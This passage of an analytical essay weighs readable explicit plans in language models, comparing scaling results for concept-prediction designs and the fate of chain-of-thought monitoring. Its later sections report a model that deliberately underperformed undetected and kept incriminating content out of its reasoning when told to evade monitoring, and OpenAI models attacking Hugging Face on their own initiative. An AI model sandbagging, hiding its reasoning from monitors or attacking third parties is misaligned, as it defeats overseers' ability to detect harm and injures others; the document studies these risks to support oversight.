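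The strongest argument for written plans is that anyone who knows the language can read and edit them. A town official can change "the levee held" to "the levee did not hold" in an outline without knowing anything about the model. A vector system could allow similar edits by encoding a replacement sentence, but someone would have to build that feature, and the official would still depend on the encoder to preserve the "not".

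A system could combine vector and written plans. Hwang and colleagues suggest working mostly in vectors and converting them to words at critical points. In the flood report, those points might be any sentences that assign blame or state a cost. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains one model both to answer questions using vectors and to translate those vectors into written steps. However, the only way to check whether the written steps match the real reasoning is to edit the vectors.

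## Whether readable plans survive scaling and competition

Most systems with explicit plans are small by current standards. Developers will build such plans into larger models only if they still improve performance, and observers also need the plans to stay readable. A planner's codes might keep improving a model's predictions while becoming impossible to interpret, or they might stay readable but stop helping.

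### Gains in larger models

Perplexity falls as models grow, so a drop of half a point means more in a large model than in a small one. A fairer comparison uses the relative gain,

$$G = \frac{P_{\text{baseline}} - P_{\text{concept}}}{P_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $P_{\text{baseline}}$ is the perplexity of an ordinary model and $P_{\text{concept}}$ that of the model with predicted concepts. For CoCoMix, which predicts named features at every token, the web-text results of Tack and colleagues give gains of 2.4% at 69 million parameters, 2.5% at 386 million and 2.8% at 1.38 billion. The slight rise could be an effect of rounding. The published perplexities at the largest size, 14.3 and 13.9, are compatible with any gain between about 2.1% and 3.5%. The gain does seem to hold steady over a 20-fold range of sizes. However, this comparison ignores CoCoMix's extra computation, which is probably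 larger in the biggest model.

The trend for ConceptLM, which predicts a vector for the next four tokens, depends on the baseline. The table gives relative gains calculated from the web-text perplexities Liu and colleagues published for GPT-2 models.

| GPT-2 size | Two extra ordinary layers, over plain GPT-2 | ConceptLM, over plain GPT-2 | ConceptLM, over parameter-matched GPT-2 | ConceptLM, over ContextLM |
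|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 3.7% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 355M | 1.7% | 6.5% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 774M | 0.7% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 1.5B | 0.3% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

ConceptLM's gain over plain GPT-2 shrinks by more than 40% between the smallest and largest models, but most of this apparent decline comes from the shrinking value of extra layers. The concept module adds two layers, which is a sixth more for the 12-layer model and only a twenty-fourth more for the 48-layer one. Two extra ordinary layers also help the small model a lot and the large one hardly at all. Extending the trend without accounting for this would predict that the gain disappears in a model of ordinary commercial size.

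The parameter-matched baseline removes that effect, and the remaining gain stays between 3% and 5%. The gain falls with each increase in size above 355 million parameters, so results from four sizes can't rule out a slow decline. The largest models also had little training for their size. Every model was trained on 8 billion tokens, which is about 65 per parameter for the smallest and five for the largest.

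ContextLM has a slower module but no explicit concept target, so the last column comes closest to measuring how much predicting a concept helps. The benefit is small, but it doesn't shrink in the larger models.

Liu and colleagues also trained ConceptLM versions of the Pythia family of models, but without a baseline that had the same number of parameters. ConceptLM's gain over plain Pythia fell from 18% at 70 million parameters to 2% at 410 million. ConceptLM adds two layers, which is a large addition to the smallest Pythia's six. ContextLM did slightly better than ConceptLM at both sizes.

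The advantage of the 8.9-billion-parameter NCP-ArchPreview also depends on the baseline. It had a relative gain of 8.7% over the plain OLMo-3-7B at the end of the first training stage, but no gain over an OLMo of equal size in the shorter controlled runs.

NCP-ArchPreview roughly matches models of equal size and outperforms models that need equal computation. The first comparison is the fair one for a developer with limited memory, and the second is fair for a developer with a limited computing budget.

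The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* also compares the two designs at several computing budgets, using the best settings and split between model size and data the team found for each. The concept design was 1.74 times as efficient, reaching the same loss with about 57% of the computation. That figure includes the benefit of the extra connections between layers, which also help ordinary models. In a separate test, the team added first the connections and then the concept target, and each addition lowered the loss.

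The gain over plain OLMo grew throughout the first stage of training but was only 2.7% after the second, which used selected data. The team tried three training configurations in the second stage, and those with lower training loss did worse on benchmarks, so a lasting gain in perplexity may not make a model more useful.

These results suggest that predicted concepts can make training more efficient in models of up to about 9 billion parameters. They don't show that the advantage grows with size, and they don't measure readability. The team also found that concept vectors improved a drafter, a small model that speeds up writing by guessing several tokens for the main model to check. With the vectors, the main model accepted runs of guesses 4.17% longer on average. This gives a company a reason to keep the concepts whether or not anyone can interpret them.

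### Does readability improve or decline with scale?

The pessimistic argument is that the training loss gives no reason to prefer a readable code for the next paragraph over an unreadable one that leads to equally good predictions. If the unreadable code works slightly better, training favors it. A larger model can represent more complicated codes, so training is more likely to find one that works well and matches no human category.

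The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. In Wang and colleagues' work on planning tokens, readable arithmetic labels helped the smallest model but hurt the largest, while learned labels helped both. However, those two models came from different families, and the arithmetic labels were crude. Nothing in this kind of training protects readability, but researchers have not measured how readable learned plans are across a wide range of model sizes, so we cannot conclude that readability must decline.

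Guide Labs argues the opposite from its work on Steerling-8B, whose output layer works through named concepts. The company trained two types of model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, over a thousandfold range of computation. It tracked four measures:

- how often the model fails to detect a labelled concept
- how entangled the concepts are with one another
- how much of each prediction passes through concepts
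- how well each concept's learned vector matches its human label

All four improved with scale. Guide Labs also trained both types with and without the concept module, and found that the module raised the loss by a small amount that stayed constant as computation increased. From the small models, it forecast Steerling-8B's final loss to within 0.11 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. That error is equivalent to about 12% in perplexity, which is more than any gain in the ConceptLM table. The forecast is therefore useful for planning a training run but too rough for comparing designs that differ only slightly in loss.

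Guide Labs supplies labels for its concepts and adds losses that reward the model for using them, so its results don't contradict the claim about training on text loss alone. They do show that models trained with labels can keep improving on these measures up to 8 billion parameters. Some of that improvement is expected, because larger models generally fit their training labels better. The share of each prediction that passes through concepts also includes unnamed concepts, and none of the four measures directly tests for leakage.

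A constant gap in loss may not be a constant cost either. Suppose an ordinary model trained with computation $C$ reaches a loss of $b + aC^{-\alpha}$, and the interpretable version is always worse by $\delta$. To reach the same loss, the interpretable model needs computation $C'$, where

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{aC^{-\alpha}}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The term $aC^{-\alpha}$ is the loss that more computation could still remove. It shrinks as training gets larger, so the ratio rises. With invented values of $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, the interpretable model needs 1.4 times the computation when 1 nat of removable loss remains and 3.4 times when 0.3 remains. The ratio would stay constant only if the gap $\delta$ shrank in proportion to the removable loss. Guide Labs' experiments were at a much smaller scale than the largest current models, where this difference would matter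 most.

CoCoMix falls between the two positions because its labels come from features that another model learned. Tack and colleagues describe its concepts as a transparent way to guide the model, but they support this with selected steering examples from one model size, which can't show a trend across sizes.

### Written reasoning as the plan in current use

The leading models of late 2026 rely on a much simpler explicit plan, called a chain of thought. Before they answer, they write out their reasoning in ordinary words that anyone can read. A model asked for the flood report might first write that the cost section needs the number of ruined houses and that the outlook should return to the culvert.

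Models write these notes because the notes improve their answers. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that a network's depth limits how much computation it can do in one step, but it can carry a line of thought further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. Hashim credits most of the progress in reasoning over the previous two years to this technique. Readability has therefore been a by-product of performance. That protects it more strongly than good intentions would, but only as long as the words remain useful.

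The notes that reasoning models write are incomplete, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that checking these notes for misbehavior can work far better than checking actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm.

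### Cheaper reasoning without words

Storing intermediate results as words takes a lot of computation, since the model has to generate every token. Researchers working on latent reasoning try to replace the words with vectors. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Think Silently, Think Fast*. They merge the embeddings of several consecutive tokens into one and train a model to predict the next merged embedding. They then use reinforcement learning to favor shorter routes to an answer. A user can choose how many tokens to merge, so a calculation of 100 tokens might take 20 vectors at a setting of five.

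On four sets of maths problems, this method shortened the reasoning by 53.3% but performed 4.8% worse than written reasoning. That trade-off is reasonable for a company that serves easy questions in bulk, but not for one that wants the best possible answers. Ramji and colleagues' learned symbols saved more tokens with a smaller loss of accuracy, which suggests that the loss from leaving words out is shrinking, although the two studies used different models and tests.

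A less drastic approach keeps the written notes but has the model do more computation between them. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the appeal to lower computing costs at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models. But a model that does more computation per step needs to write less, so it could settle the order of the flood report's five sections without listing them.

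Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report but said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, could do little in one step, so if he is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

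Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and found Astra better behaved overall.

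The cause is in dispute. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supported both sides. It examined how well models reason without written steps and how far they can control the steps they do write. Lower perplexity before later training improved reasoning without written steps, and so did some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written steps. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

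Other evidence supports this. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects results in which models with better perplexity are also better able to work without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

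CoCoMix, ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview, which predict concepts, all lower perplexity. If the link between perplexity and written reasoning holds for them too, they would make written reasoning slightly less necessary, and the concepts an observer could read instead would cover a few words at most. Nobody appears to have tested whether the link holds for these models.

### What laboratories have said

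*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is the broadest public position. It called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The signatories included Pachocki and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but a recommendation by individual researchers doesn't bind their employers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told followers that if the reports about Astra were true, its design seemed to break one of the industry's few red lines, though no company had formally agreed to that line in the paper.

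OpenAI has made the strongest written commitment to monitorability. Its safety overview calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, Astra's system card adds that the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but doesn't define the limit. Outsiders can't hold OpenAI to a limit they don't know, and the company released Astra after measuring a substantial decline in monitorability.

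OpenAI has made the decline easier to measure, though. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the company's monitorability test data and its scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. draganover proposes that every leading laboratory also publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has already done. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are also discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought.

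Those discussions are partly a hedge. Korbak said the method has "no good substitute now", and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year the method will very probably no longer do what OpenAI needs.

Training pressure on a readable plan can make it less informative, but it may also be possible to train plans to be more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output, without using labels or a monitor. In models with normal reasoning, this made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. A laboratory could in principle apply this to a model that no longer needs to write much, but the model would then write partly for the observer's benefit, which would use extra tokens.

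### Who would pay for readable plans

The strongest commercial reason to keep reasoning readable comes from accidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the outside investigations, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined" the work. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. That gives the company some reason to keep what it monitors readable.

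Regulation adds a weaker incentive to keep models readable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the European Union's code of practice turns the position paper's request to report on monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. But a company can comply by reporting that its model has become harder to read. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues for more than reporting, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability and greater capability should not reduce scrutiny.

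Customers who use a model to write reports see the finished text and the bill. Unless they have to explain how the model reached its conclusions, shorter reasoning in vectors gives them the same product for less money. A laboratory whose models reason in words would therefore have higher costs than rivals whose models don't. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. An agreement among competitors would remove much of the cost disadvantage. Without one, written plans are most likely to survive on hard problems, where models still need words to get the answer right.
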